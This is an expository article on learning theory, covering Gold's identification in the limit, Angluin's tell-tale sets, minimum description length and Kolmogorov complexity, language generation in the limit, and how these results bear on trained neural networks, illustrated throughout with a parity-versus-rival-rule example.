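# When a learner converges to the correct rule: identification in the limit, universal prediction, minimum description length, and trained neural networks

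## What it means for a learner to converge to a correct rule

Learning theory is the mathematical study of procedures that draw general rules from examples. One of its central questions is whether a procedure that receives examples forever must eventually be right. In three theories, the answer is yes, under different conditions and in different senses of "right". Identification in the limit, which Gold introduced in 1967, is about procedures that settle on a correct rule. Universal prediction, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Solomonoff, is about forecasts that become correct. Minimum message length and minimum description length, two closely related traditions, are about procedures that choose the rule giving the shortest description of the data. Researchers now disagree about what these theories imply for neural networks, which often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples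 and learn by a method quite unlike the procedures in the theorems.

### Learners, hypotheses and data streams

A data stream is an infinite sequence of observations, but only a finite beginning is available at any moment. A learner is a procedure that takes this beginning and returns either a hypothesis (a candidate rule) or a prediction. A hypothesis can be a program, a grammar, a probability distribution or a setting of a network's weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* uses much the same vocabulary and treats "learner", "scientist" and "inductive method" as names for the same thing, a function from finite sequences of observations to hypotheses.

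The parity rule accepts a finite string of 0s and 1s if it has an even number of 1s, so it accepts 0110 and rejects 0111. Suppose a rival rule matches parity on every string of up to 20 symbols and gives the opposite answer on every longer string. A learner could see all 2,097,151 strings of length 20 or less, each with its correct label, and the labels would not favor parity over the rival. Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) discusses at length. Green emeralds examined before some time t fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, where "grue" applies to green things examined before t and to blue things otherwise.

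A problem is realizable if the true rule is among the hypotheses the learner can consider. If the true rule is parity and the learner considers only rules based on the first three symbols, the problem is not realizable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use a slightly weaker definition in *Understanding Machine Learning*, which requires only that some available hypothesis has zero error on the examples the source produces. By that definition, a learner whose only hypothesis is the rival faces a realizable problem if the source never produces a string longer than 20 symbols.

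A learner cannot choose between parity and the rival from data alone. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that exactly k^(n−m) rules then fit the observations, and that for any unseen input, an equal share of these rules gives each label. If the example is extended to include the 2,097,152 strings of length 21, then 2^2,097,152 rules match parity on all shorter strings, and exactly half of them accept any given string of length 21. A learner that gave all these rules equal weight would therefore predict no better than chance on strings of that length.

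Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. It can exclude hypotheses, as when a learner considers only straight lines, or it can express a preference among them, as when a learner considers every program but tries short ones first. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such preferences "soft" biases and argues that good generalisation does not require exclusion.

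### Four kinds of success

A learner identifies a rule in the limit if, after changing its hypothesis finitely many times, it settles permanently on a correct one. Suppose labelled strings arrive in order of length, and the correct rule is either parity or one of a family of rivals, where rival n reverses parity's labels on all strings longer than n. A learner that conjectures parity until a label contradicts it will succeed. If parity is correct, the learner never changes its hypothesis. If rival n is correct, the first string of length n + 1 contradicts parity, and the learner switches once to rival n and keeps it. A learner that always conjectures the nearest rival still consistent with the data fails when parity is correct, because it changes its hypothesis at every new length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through both policies using emeralds as the example, and notes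 that the successful learner gets no signal when it has reached the correct hypothesis.

Predicting the data that arrive is a weaker goal than converging to a correct rule. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) describes a black box that prints bits, perhaps the binary digits of π, while an observer tries to guess the program inside. Many different programs compute π, so a learner could name a new one at every step and predict every digit correctly without ever settling on one. *Algorithmic Pseudorandomness in Quantum Setups* (2014) formally defines this goal as "identification by next value", which requires that, from some point on, the learner always computes the next value correctly from all the earlier ones. When the forecasts are probabilities, Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) requires them to converge to the true probabilities. Solomonoff's bound on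 total error concerns this kind of success. Predictive success covers only the data that arrive, so if no string longer than 20 ever arrives, a learner that uses the rival rule predicts every label correctly.

Statistical learning theory uses a different standard. Examples are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, and the learner succeeds if its hypothesis is unlikely to mislabel a new example from that distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a guarantee for a finite class H of hypotheses and a realizable problem. A hypothesis is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is at most |H|e^(−εm). So if m is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis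 that fits the data has error of at most ε. If H contains all rules that can be described in 1,000 bits, and ε and δ are both 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough. A learner that meets this standard may still choose the rival, however. If one string in a thousand from the source is longer than 20, the rival's error is 0.1%, well below the 1% limit.

The most demanding standard is correctness on inputs the source never produced. For strings, researchers study this as length generalisation, where the test strings are longer than any training string. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) analyses a learner that tries hypotheses in order of complexity and returns the first that fits every label. Suppose the hypotheses are finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If the true automaton has c states, this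 learner needs only the labels of all strings up to length 2c − 2. Parity takes two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number, so strings up to length 2 are enough. The labels of these seven strings, including the empty string, rule out every one-state automaton, since those accept everything or nothing, and leave parity as the only two-state rule that fits.

That learner chooses parity over the rival rule because of its inductive bias. An automaton for the rival needs 43 states because it must count symbols up to the twenty-first while tracking the number of 1s. If the rival were correct, the same learner would still return parity and be wrong about every long string until it saw one.

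Trained networks have a mixed record by this standard. In experiments, transformers, the network design behind current language models, have generalised to inputs longer than those in training on some algorithmic tasks but not on others. Parity is one of the tasks researchers have used to test this. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), larger models and more training examples are in many cases not the deciding factors, so more data of the same kind does not reliably help.

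### Log loss, code length and Kolmogorov complexity

"Right" and "wrong" are too coarse for scoring a learner that forecasts with probabilities, so theorists usually use log loss. If the learner gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, and about 6.6 bits when p is 1%, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The probability the learner gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive outcomes. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over the sequence is −log₂ of that probability.

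Prediction loss can be measured in bits because predicting data well and compressing it are the same task. A prefix code assigns a string of bits to each possible message so that no codeword is the beginning of another, which lets a reader tell where each one ends. For example, the code 0, 10, 11 for three messages a, b, c has lengths 1, 2 and 2, which match the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. By the Kraft inequality, prefix codes with lengths L(x) exist exactly when the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all messages is at most 1. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that every probability distribution P therefore has a matching code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up, and every prefix code has a matching distribution. A forecaster that gives 1/2 to each label needs 2,097,151 bits for the labels of all binary strings up to length 20, while one that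 uses parity needs only the bits that describe parity itself. A two-part code counts both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that encode the labels given the rule.

A network can have a low average loss and still give a wrong output. Suppose it copies a 1,000-symbol string, giving nearly full probability to each of the first 999 symbols and 1/1,000 to the last. The copy is wrong, but the average loss is only about 0.01 bits per symbol. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that such cases are unavoidable for a broad class of transformers. If the network copies every beginning of some infinite bit string correctly and with certainty, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and the average loss on these failures tends to zero as the length grows. They tested this on a small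 transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using strings of 0s and the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the average losses on the two kinds of string moved closer, while the probability of correctly copying the string ending in a 1 fell sharply.

Codes can also measure how simple a single object is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. The string 0001 repeated 2,500 times has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed this much. Grünwald shows by counting that, under any description method, fewer than one in a million strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits. No program can compute the shortest description of every object, so in practice people use less general codes.

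The measure depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. For any two universal machines A and B, there is a constant c such that the two complexities of any object differ by at most c. The constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, and it stays the same however long the object is. It hardly matters for long data, but it can decide which of two short rules counts as simpler. In Python, parity is `s.count("1")%2==0`, which is 17 characters, and the rival is `(s.count("1")+(len(s)>20))%2==0`, which is 31. The difference is 112 bits at eight bits a character, and a program that makes one language imitate another is usually much longer than that. Someone could design a language in which the rival is a built-in command and parity needs the extra clause. Sterkenburg notes more generally that, for any given object, one can choose two machines that make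 the gap between its complexities as large as one likes.

### Neural networks and gradient training

A neural network is a function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Each setting of the weights gives one hypothesis, so the network's design determines a class of hypotheses.

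Gradient training searches this class in small steps. It usually starts from random weights. At each step, it computes how fast the loss on some training examples changes as each weight changes, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the list of those rates of change and η sets the step size. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, draws a new batch of examples for each step.

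An overparameterised network can fit its training data in many different ways. A model with two weights and one training example shows how these fits can differ on new inputs. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has input (1, 1) and target 2, so every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. Training on squared error moves both weights by the same amount, because the error always changes at the same rate with respect to each weight. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 1), and weights that start at (2, −1) end at (2.5, −0.5). Both results have zero training error, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5.

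A learner interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. Interpolation alone is weak evidence that the learner has found the correct rule. For example, the correct rule might be to accept only strings with an even number of 1s. A lookup table that stores the training labels and rejects every other string fits any correctly labelled training set, but it wrongly rejects every unseen string with an even number of 1s. Large networks have enough capacity to memorize labels in the same way. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though there was no rule to learn. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also did well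 on new images.

The classical theories fix the hypotheses, and their order or prior, before any data arrive. The learner in Chen and colleagues goes down a list of hypotheses in a fixed order. A mixture predictor, which averages many hypotheses, starts with a prior degree of belief in each. A trained network has no such list and no stated prior. Its hypothesis is the function its weights compute when training stops, which can depend on the starting point, the step size and the order of the batches. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that training may reach only some of the functions the network could express.

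A theorem about the first hypothesis on a list, or about a mixture with known prior weights, therefore applies to a network only if someone shows that gradient training finds that hypothesis or behaves like that mixture. Chen and colleagues name this mismatch as one possible reason why transformers handle longer strings on far fewer tasks than Gold's theory would allow. They think a more basic reason is that Gold's theorem guarantees success once the training strings are long enough but doesn't specify how long that is, so even a network that found the simplest fitting hypothesis might need impractically long strings.

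## Settling on one correct hypothesis: Gold and Angluin

E. Mark Gold wanted a precise model of what it means to learn a language, partly to understand how children do it. People cannot fully state the rules of a language they speak, so Gold assumed that a learner must work from examples. In his 1967 paper, "Language identification in the limit", a language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. At each step, the learner receives one piece of information about an unknown language and guesses which language it is, and the process never ends. According to the paper's abstract (reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), a class of languages is learnable if a single algorithm can identify every language in it in the limit.

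The definition applies to classes of languages because a single language is trivial to learn. A learner that always answers "parity" identifies parity without looking at any data. It is harder to find one learner that succeeds whichever language in the class is the target.

### Texts, informants and lists of languages

Gold considered two main kinds of data. A text for a language is an infinite sequence that contains every string in the language and no others. An informant contains every string over the alphabet, each labeled as in the language or not. A text for parity might begin 0, 11, 0, 1001, and an informant might begin 0 (in), 1 (out), 11 (in). Strings may come in any order and may repeat.

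The learner must succeed whatever order the examples come in. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), which studies learning computable functions from examples that eventually cover every input, explains a similar requirement. If the order were not arbitrary, the first input could encode the program to be learned, and the learner could succeed without generalising.

A learner also needs a way to name its guesses. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) concentrates on classes of languages that can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, with one procedure that decides, for any position i and string w, whether w belongs to Lᵢ. The regular languages, which are those that finite automata can recognise, have such a list. So do the context-free languages, which include nested structures such as matched brackets. The learner's hypothesis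 is then a position on the list.

### Learning by enumeration

With an informant, a simple learner identifies any class that has such a list. Like the learner that Chen and colleagues analyse, it returns the first language on the list that fits every label so far.

Let k be the first place on the list where the target appears. Each language before place k differs from the target on at least one string. The informant eventually presents that string with its correct label, after which the learner never returns that language. The target agrees with every label, so the learner never moves past place k. The learner only moves forward on the list, from place 1 to at most place k, so it changes its hypothesis at most k − 1 times. Once the labels have ruled out all the earlier languages, it stays at place k forever. Each step takes finite computation, because the search stops at place k at the latest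 and every check is decidable.

Here is a list of five rules for strings of 0s and 1s:

1. Accept nothing.
2. Accept everything.
3. Accept strings that do not end in 1.
4. Accept strings with an even number of 1s (parity).
5. Follow parity up to length 20 and reverse it on longer strings (the rival).

If parity is correct and the strings arrive in order of length, the learner proceeds as follows.

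| String received | Label | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 1, accept nothing |
| the empty string | in | 2, accept everything |
| 0 | in | 2, accept everything |
| 1 | out | 3, does not end in 1 |
| 00 | in | 3, does not end in 1 |
| 01 | out | 3, does not end in 1 |
| 10 | out | 4, parity |

The learner changes its hypothesis three times, the most possible when the target is in fourth place. It might need fewer changes if the strings came in a different order. For example, if 10 came right after the empty string, its label would eliminate rules 2 and 3 at once. If the rival were correct, the learner would make a fourth and final change at the first string of length 21.

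A learner can identify very large classes by this method. Gold's abstract gives the example of the context-sensitive languages, which include all the context-free ones apart from technicalities about the empty string. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the result for every countable class, without requiring the learner to be computable. A computable learner of this kind needs a computable list of rules that always give an answer. No such list contains every computable rule, and Putnam's diagonal argument against universal learners relies on this fact.

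### Why positive examples are not enough

The same learner can fail on a text. Rule 2 on the list above, "accept everything", is compatible with every string, so a learner that reaches it will keep it forever, even if parity is correct. Moving rule 2 to the end of the list solves the problem here. A text for parity contains 11, which rules out rule 3, and the learner then stops at parity.

Some infinite classes are also easy to identify from text. One is the class of all finite languages. The learner can guess that the language consists of exactly the strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the language has appeared, the guess is correct and never changes. But Gold proved that adding even one infinite language to this class makes it impossible to identify from text.

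For any given learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails. Let the infinite language L have members a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and suppose the learner identifies every finite language.

1. Present a₁ again and again. An endless repetition of a₁ is a text for the language {a₁}, so the learner must guess {a₁} at some point.
2. As soon as it does, present a₂ again and again. If this continued forever, the whole stream would be a text for {a₁, a₂}, so the learner must at some point guess {a₁, a₂}.
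3. Then switch to a₃ until the learner guesses {a₁, a₂, a₃}, and continue in this way through all the members of L.

Each stage ends after finitely many steps, so the stream contains every member of L and nothing else, which makes it a text for L. But the learner guesses a finite language infinitely often, and all of those guesses are wrong. A learner that identifies every finite language therefore fails on L. The argument holds however much computing power the learner has.

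The regular languages include every finite language and also infinite ones such as parity, so no learner can identify them all from text. A learner can identify even the context-sensitive languages from an informant. A text contains no evidence against a guess that is too large. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, calls this problem over-generalisation. The learner settles on a language that strictly contains the target, and every later example fits it.

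### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can avoid this problem. A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite set T of members of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a smaller language inside L. Angluin proved that a computable learner can identify a listed class from text if and only if some program can list the members of a tell-tale set for each language in the class. The program need not indicate when it has listed the last member. For a learner with unlimited computing power, it is enough that the sets exist.

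The condition is necessary because any learner that identifies L from text has a locking sequence for L, a result Shafer credits to a 1975 paper by Blum and Blum. A locking sequence is a finite sequence of members of L after which the learner guesses L and no further members of L can change its guess. If there were no such sequence, one could take any text for L and insert, after each of its strings, members of L that make the learner change its guess. The result would still be a text for L, but the learner would change its guess infinitely often on it and so would not identify L.

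Let T be the set of strings in the locking sequence. Suppose the class also has a language L′ that contains T and is a proper subset of L. The locking sequence followed by a text for L′ is itself a text for L′, since all its strings belong to L′. They all belong to L as well, so the learner keeps guessing L after the locking sequence and fails to identify L′. If the learner identifies the whole class, no such L′ can exist, so T is a tell-tale set for L.

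Angluin's proof of the converse gives a learner that works for every class meeting the condition. After n examples, the learner runs the listing program for n steps on each of the first n languages. It returns the first language that contains all the examples and whose tell-tale set, as far as the program has listed it, is among the examples. A wrong language that comes before the target eventually fails this test. To keep passing, it would have to contain the whole target, since otherwise some example would eventually fall outside it, and its tell-tale set would have to lie inside the target. The target would then be a smaller language containing that tell-tale set, which the definition rules out.

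Shafer's notes give two classes that differ by a single language, and only one passes the test. The class that passes consists of the sets that contain every natural number except one. None of these sets is a subset of another, so any single element of a set serves as its tell-tale set. A learner can succeed by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. If the missing number is 7, the guess becomes correct once 1 to 6 have all appeared and never changes afterwards.

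If we add the set of all natural numbers to the class, that set has no tell-tale set, because any finite T omits some number n, and the set of all numbers except n contains T and is a proper subset of the full set. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) constructs a misleading text for the same class over the integers. The text holds back one number until the learner guesses that it is the missing one, then presents it and holds back another. Every integer eventually appears, and the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often. The class contains no finite language, so Gold's theorem does not cover it, but Angluin's does.

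The same problem arises for parity if the class also includes, for every n, the language of strings that have an even number of 1s and are at most n symbols long. Any finite set of strings with an even number of 1s fits both parity and one of these length-limited languages. The rivals from the previous section are easier to handle because rival n accepts long strings with an odd number of 1s. It is therefore not a subset of parity, and a text for it eventually contains a string that parity rejects.

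Angluin also found less artificial classes that pass. One consists of the languages described by patterns that join and repeat symbols, such as a(bc)⁺, where the plus sign means "one or more times". Each symbol in a pattern matches at least one symbol of the string, so each string belongs to only finitely many of these languages. Angluin proved that every listed class with this property is identifiable from text. But if repetition can also mean "zero times", the class is not identifiable when the alphabet has two or more symbols.

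The enumeration learner, given an informant, keeps each guess until an example contradicts it. Lange and colleagues describe an identifiable class that no computable learner can learn from text this way, because such a learner could be used to decide whether any given program halts. On such a class, a successful learner must sometimes guess a language that is too large and later withdraw the guess, although every example so far has fitted it. Angluin's learner can do this when the listing program produces another member of a tell-tale set and that member has not yet appeared in the text.

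### Keeping one program or changing between correct ones

Gold's definition requires the learner to settle on one hypothesis, a standard now known as explanatory learning. A weaker standard, behaviourally correct learning, allows the learner to change programs forever, provided that all but finitely many of them compute the correct function. The learner from the previous section that names a new program for π at every step meets this standard. Behaviourally correct learning goes back to Barzdin and others, and Case and Smith gave it a general treatment in 1983.

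In general, a learner can't keep its first program for as long as the later ones are equivalent to it, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. Lange and colleagues report that a computable behaviourally correct learner can identify some classes from text that no computable explanatory learner can. For behaviourally correct learning, it is enough that tell-tale sets exist, even if no program can list them. Gold's misleading text still defeats such learners, because it leads them to guess finite languages instead of L.

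The extra power depends on hypotheses that may run forever on some inputs. Lange and colleagues show how to turn a behaviourally correct learner into an explanatory one when every hypothesis gives an answer on every input. The new learner keeps its current hypothesis until an example contradicts it or the original learner's latest hypothesis disagrees with it on one of the first n strings, where n grows with the data. Once the original learner's hypotheses are all correct, any error in the new learner's hypothesis will eventually show up as a disagreement. The new learner then switches to a correct hypothesis and never changes it again.

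Behaviourally correct learning is the more natural standard for a neural network in training, because its weights keep changing with each new batch and different weights can compute the same function. If two units in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. A small change in the weights may also alter the network's scores without changing any of its yes-or-no answers. A network that keeps giving the right answers for parity should therefore count as having learned it, even if its weights are still changing.

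Even this weaker standard is demanding, because from some point on the network would have to label every string correctly, including strings far longer than any it had received. A slight drift in the weights could change the label of one of them. Whether gradient training ever meets this standard is a separate question, but if it did, the construction above would apply, because a network of fixed size with finite-precision weights needs only a bounded amount of computation to label any string it can process. One could store a copy of the network and replace it with the current version only when the copy mislabelled an example or disagreed with the current version on one of the first n strings. The stored copy would eventually stop changing.

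### What the guarantee leaves out

Identification in the limit puts no bound on how long a learner takes to reach the correct hypothesis. Take a class with only two languages, {0} and {0, 1}. A learner that guesses {0} until it sees a 1, and {0, 1} from then on, identifies both from text. It changes its guess at most once, but a text for {0, 1} can repeat 0 any number of times before the first 1 appears, and the learner is wrong until then.

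The same two languages show why a learner may be unable to tell when it has converged. A learner required to announce when its guess is final would, on a text that repeats 0 forever, have to announce {0} after some finite number of examples. If the next example were a 1, the announcement would be wrong. So no learner that must announce success can identify even this class from text, although identifying it in the limit is trivial. Lange and colleagues note that, in general, it is undecidable whether a learner has reached its final hypothesis. An informant helps if the list of candidate rules is finite, since the learner can announce success when only one rule remains. With the five rules above and strings in order of length, parity becomes certain at the first string of length 21. If the list contains a rival for every length, parity never becomes certain.

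The delay is less arbitrary when the examples are drawn at random. Suppose the draws are independent and the distribution gives a positive probability to every string in the target and to no other string. If the target is {0, 1} and 1 has probability 1/1,000, the chance that the learner is still wrong after t draws is 0.999ᵗ, which is about 37% after 1,000 draws and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Charikar and colleagues cite a general result: for any identifiable class, some learner's probability of error falls exponentially with the number of examples. For a class that is not identifiable, no learner can make the probability of error tend to zero for every target and distribution. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, also note that the classes that satisfy Angluin's condition are exactly those identifiable from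 random data, just as they are for adversarial data. The speed still depends on the distribution, and no fixed number of examples is enough for all distributions. If 1 had probability one in a billion, 10,000 examples would almost certainly not include it.

Gold's model also makes no use of how often a string occurs. Shafer gives the example of children who say "goed" instead of "went". They receive little correction and tend to ignore what they do receive, yet they eventually stop. Shafer suggests that they may notice that "goed" is rare although "go" is common, and treat its absence as evidence against it. In Gold's model, a learner must succeed on every text, including texts in which some string in the language first appears arbitrarily late, so a string's absence so far is never firm evidence that it is outside the language. Shafer gives this and the lack of any limit on time or data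 as reasons for moving to the statistical theory described in the previous section.

The bound on changes of mind also offers limited reassurance, because k can be enormous. If a list gives rules in order of length, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe can have around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ others ahead of it, far more than any computer could check. The statistical guarantee from the previous section needs only a modest number of examples for a class of that size, but it allows a small error and doesn't provide a way to find a rule that fits.

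The guarantee also assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that the list contains the target. If parity is missing from the list of five rules and the learner receives an informant for parity, it will settle on the rival and be right about every string up to length 20. The next string contradicts the rival, and no rule remains. With an infinite list that does not contain the target, the learner either runs out of consistent rules or keeps changing forever, since an informant eventually refutes every wrong rule. The failure can be harder to notice on a text, because if the list contains "accept everything", the learner may settle on it for good and no example will contradict it.

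Finally, the examples must be correct. A single wrong label in an informant makes the enumeration learner permanently reject the true rule. With a text, one error can make the task impossible for any learner. Li and colleagues show this for the sets that omit exactly one element, a class that is easy to identify from clean data. If one example in the text may be wrong, a stream that lists every element once could come from any set in the class, with that set's missing element as the error, so no learner can tell which set is the target.

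## Easier goals than identification: lists, traces and generation

No learner can identify even the regular languages from text, yet children and language models learn much richer languages mostly from positive examples. Since 2024, a series of papers has kept most of Gold's setting but given the learner an easier goal or more informative data.

### Producing valid strings without knowing the language

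Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a learner that must produce strings from the target language instead of naming it. An adversary picks a language from a list of infinite languages and presents a text for it. After each example, the learner outputs one string and gets no feedback on it. The learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output belongs to the language and has not yet appeared in the text. They proved that a single algorithm does this for every countable collection of infinite languages. The algorithm only needs a way to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

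Generation can be easy even when identification is impossible. Let clipped language n contain all strings with an even number of 1s, except those that are longer than n and end in 1. For example, clipped language 3 contains 011 but not 0011. No learner can identify the class made up of parity and all the clipped languages from text, because any finite set of parity's strings is also contained in some clipped language, so parity has no tell-tale set. But every language in the class contains all the strings that have an even number of 1s and end in 0, so a learner can generate correctly from the start by outputting unseen strings of this kind.

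Some classes have no such safe strings. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each language is an arithmetic progression of integers plus an arbitrary finite set. No unseen number ever belongs to every language that fits what the learner has seen, so the learner has to choose a language to generate from. The enumeration learner can choose one that is too large and keep it forever.

Their algorithm avoids this by using critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also fits them. After t examples, the learner examines the first t languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs the first string in it that is not among the examples.

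To see why this works, suppose the target is the kth language in the list. If an earlier language does not contain the whole target, a string that rules it out eventually appears in the text. Once all such languages are ruled out, every earlier language that still fits contains the target, so the target is critical and remains so. Any critical language further down the list must then be a subset of the target. Once t is also at least k, the last critical language is the target or a subset of it, and all its strings are valid.

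Suppose the list begins with parity, followed by clipped languages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the text presents parity's strings in order of length. After the empty string, 0, 00 and 11, the last critical language is clipped language 2, and the learner outputs 000. When 011 arrives, it rules out clipped language 2, so the learner moves to clipped language 3, and it keeps changing languages in this way forever. From the second example on, the learner always has the wrong language, but every string it outputs is valid.

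In general, no program can decide whether one infinite language is a subset of another, so the full algorithm compares languages only on a finite initial list of strings, which it lengthens over time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that if the collection is finite, some fixed number of distinct examples is enough for valid generation, whichever language is the target. No fixed number is enough for identification, even with only two languages, if one is an infinite proper subset of the other.

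### The price of covering the whole language

In the example above, the learner cannot produce every string in parity at any step, because its current language always lacks the longer strings that end in 1. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm can restrict itself to sparser and sparser parts of the target, and they left open whether another algorithm could avoid this.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered this question for a large class of generators. In their setting, the examples are random draws from the target, as in the previous section. The learner returns a generator, a program that produces strings at random, and the generator's support is the set of strings it can produce. The learner is consistent if, with probability tending to 1, the support contains only unseen strings from the target. It has breadth if,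 with probability tending to 1, the support contains every such string. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no learner can have both properties on a class that is not identifiable from text, provided that a program can decide which strings are in a generator's support. This condition holds for any generator that builds text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using finite computation for each token, as current language models do.

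In Gold's original setting, suppose that from some point on the generator's support is exactly the unseen part of the target. A program can then determine whether any string is in the target by checking whether it is in the support or among the examples. The enumeration learner could use these answers in place of an informant's labels to identify the target. So if a class is not identifiable, no such generator exists for it.

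Kalavasis and colleagues found that if the generator must eventually stop changing, allowing it to miss finitely many strings does not help. A learner can still cover a substantial part of the language over time. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a result in which coverage is the share of the target's first n strings, in a fixed order, that the learner ever outputs. For every countable collection, some algorithm eventually keeps this share above any given level below one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, since the text may present the other half of the strings first.

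If the learner also receives negative examples, meaning strings labelled as outside the target, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback language models receive after their initial training may be important for this reason.

### Guessing a short list

In k-list identification, the learner returns k guesses at every step and succeeds if, from some point on, every list includes a correct guess. Two guesses are enough for parity and the clipped languages. The first guess is always parity, and the second is the clipped language with the smallest n that fits the examples. If the target is clipped language 7, the second guess becomes correct when the first string of length 7 ending in 1 arrives.

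Charikar and colleagues proved that a countable collection is k-list identifiable if and only if it is the union of k collections, each identifiable with a single guess. Given such a union, k learners can run side by side and pool their guesses. The proof of the converse extends Angluin's tell-tale condition to k levels. The smallest list that works has two guesses for sets of integers that omit at most one number, and three for sets that omit at most two. Some countable collections are not k-list identifiable for any finite k.

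In ordinary classification, letting the learner output a list of k hypotheses does not expand what is learnable, because the learner can test all k on fresh labelled examples and keep the best. A learner that sees only positive examples cannot run this test. If the target is clipped language 7, parity also fits every example, so both stay on the list and the learner can never tell which is right.

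### Adding information to the examples

Besides bare examples, the text used to train language models often contains extra information, such as comments in computer code or the intermediate steps of a calculation. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 model this information and examine how much of it is enough for identification.

In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) label every prefix of each positive example. The labels show whether the prefix is itself in the language and which next symbols can still lead to a string in the language. Suppose the target contains only strings of 1s, and the rival language contains every string. Positive examples without labels can never rule out the rival, but a label showing that 0 cannot come next does so at once, because it excludes infinitely many strings. The paper proves that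 if a nonempty regular target differs from another regular language, some string in the target has different labels under the two languages. The enumeration learner can therefore identify every nonempty regular language from labelled positive examples.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all regular languages from this labeled data, even approximately. The result covers learners whose hypotheses are not automata, including neural networks.

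A computational trace is a fuller annotation that records the steps a machine takes on an input. *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) proves that a learner given perfect traces can identify every language that a Turing machine (the standard model of a general computer) can recognise. For a finite automaton, for example, the trace of a string lists the states the automaton passes through. The automaton has finitely many transitions, so every transition that accepted strings use eventually appears in the traces, and the learner can copy the machine from them.

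Much less information is enough when the examples are input-output pairs of a function. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* shows that all computable functions, even those that give no answer on some inputs, are learnable if the learner also gets a rough upper bound on the running time for each input. Without such a bound, a learner going down a list of programs can get stuck waiting for one that may never answer. The bound lets the learner pair each program with a time allowance, such as ten times the bound, and reject the pair if the program doesn't give the correct answer in time.

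The annotation does not have to come from a machine. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026), Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju attach one of a few "colours" to each prefix of a string. With an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to make any countable collection identifiable. In *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (2026), the same researchers reduce the annotation to one bit per string for infinite languages. For each pair of languages in which one is a proper subset of the other, they choose a new string from the smaller language. They colour it red if the smaller language is the target and blue if the larger one is. All remaining strings are blue. When the smaller language is the target, the red string eventually appears and rules out the larger one. This prevents over-generalisation, so the enumeration learner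 succeeds.

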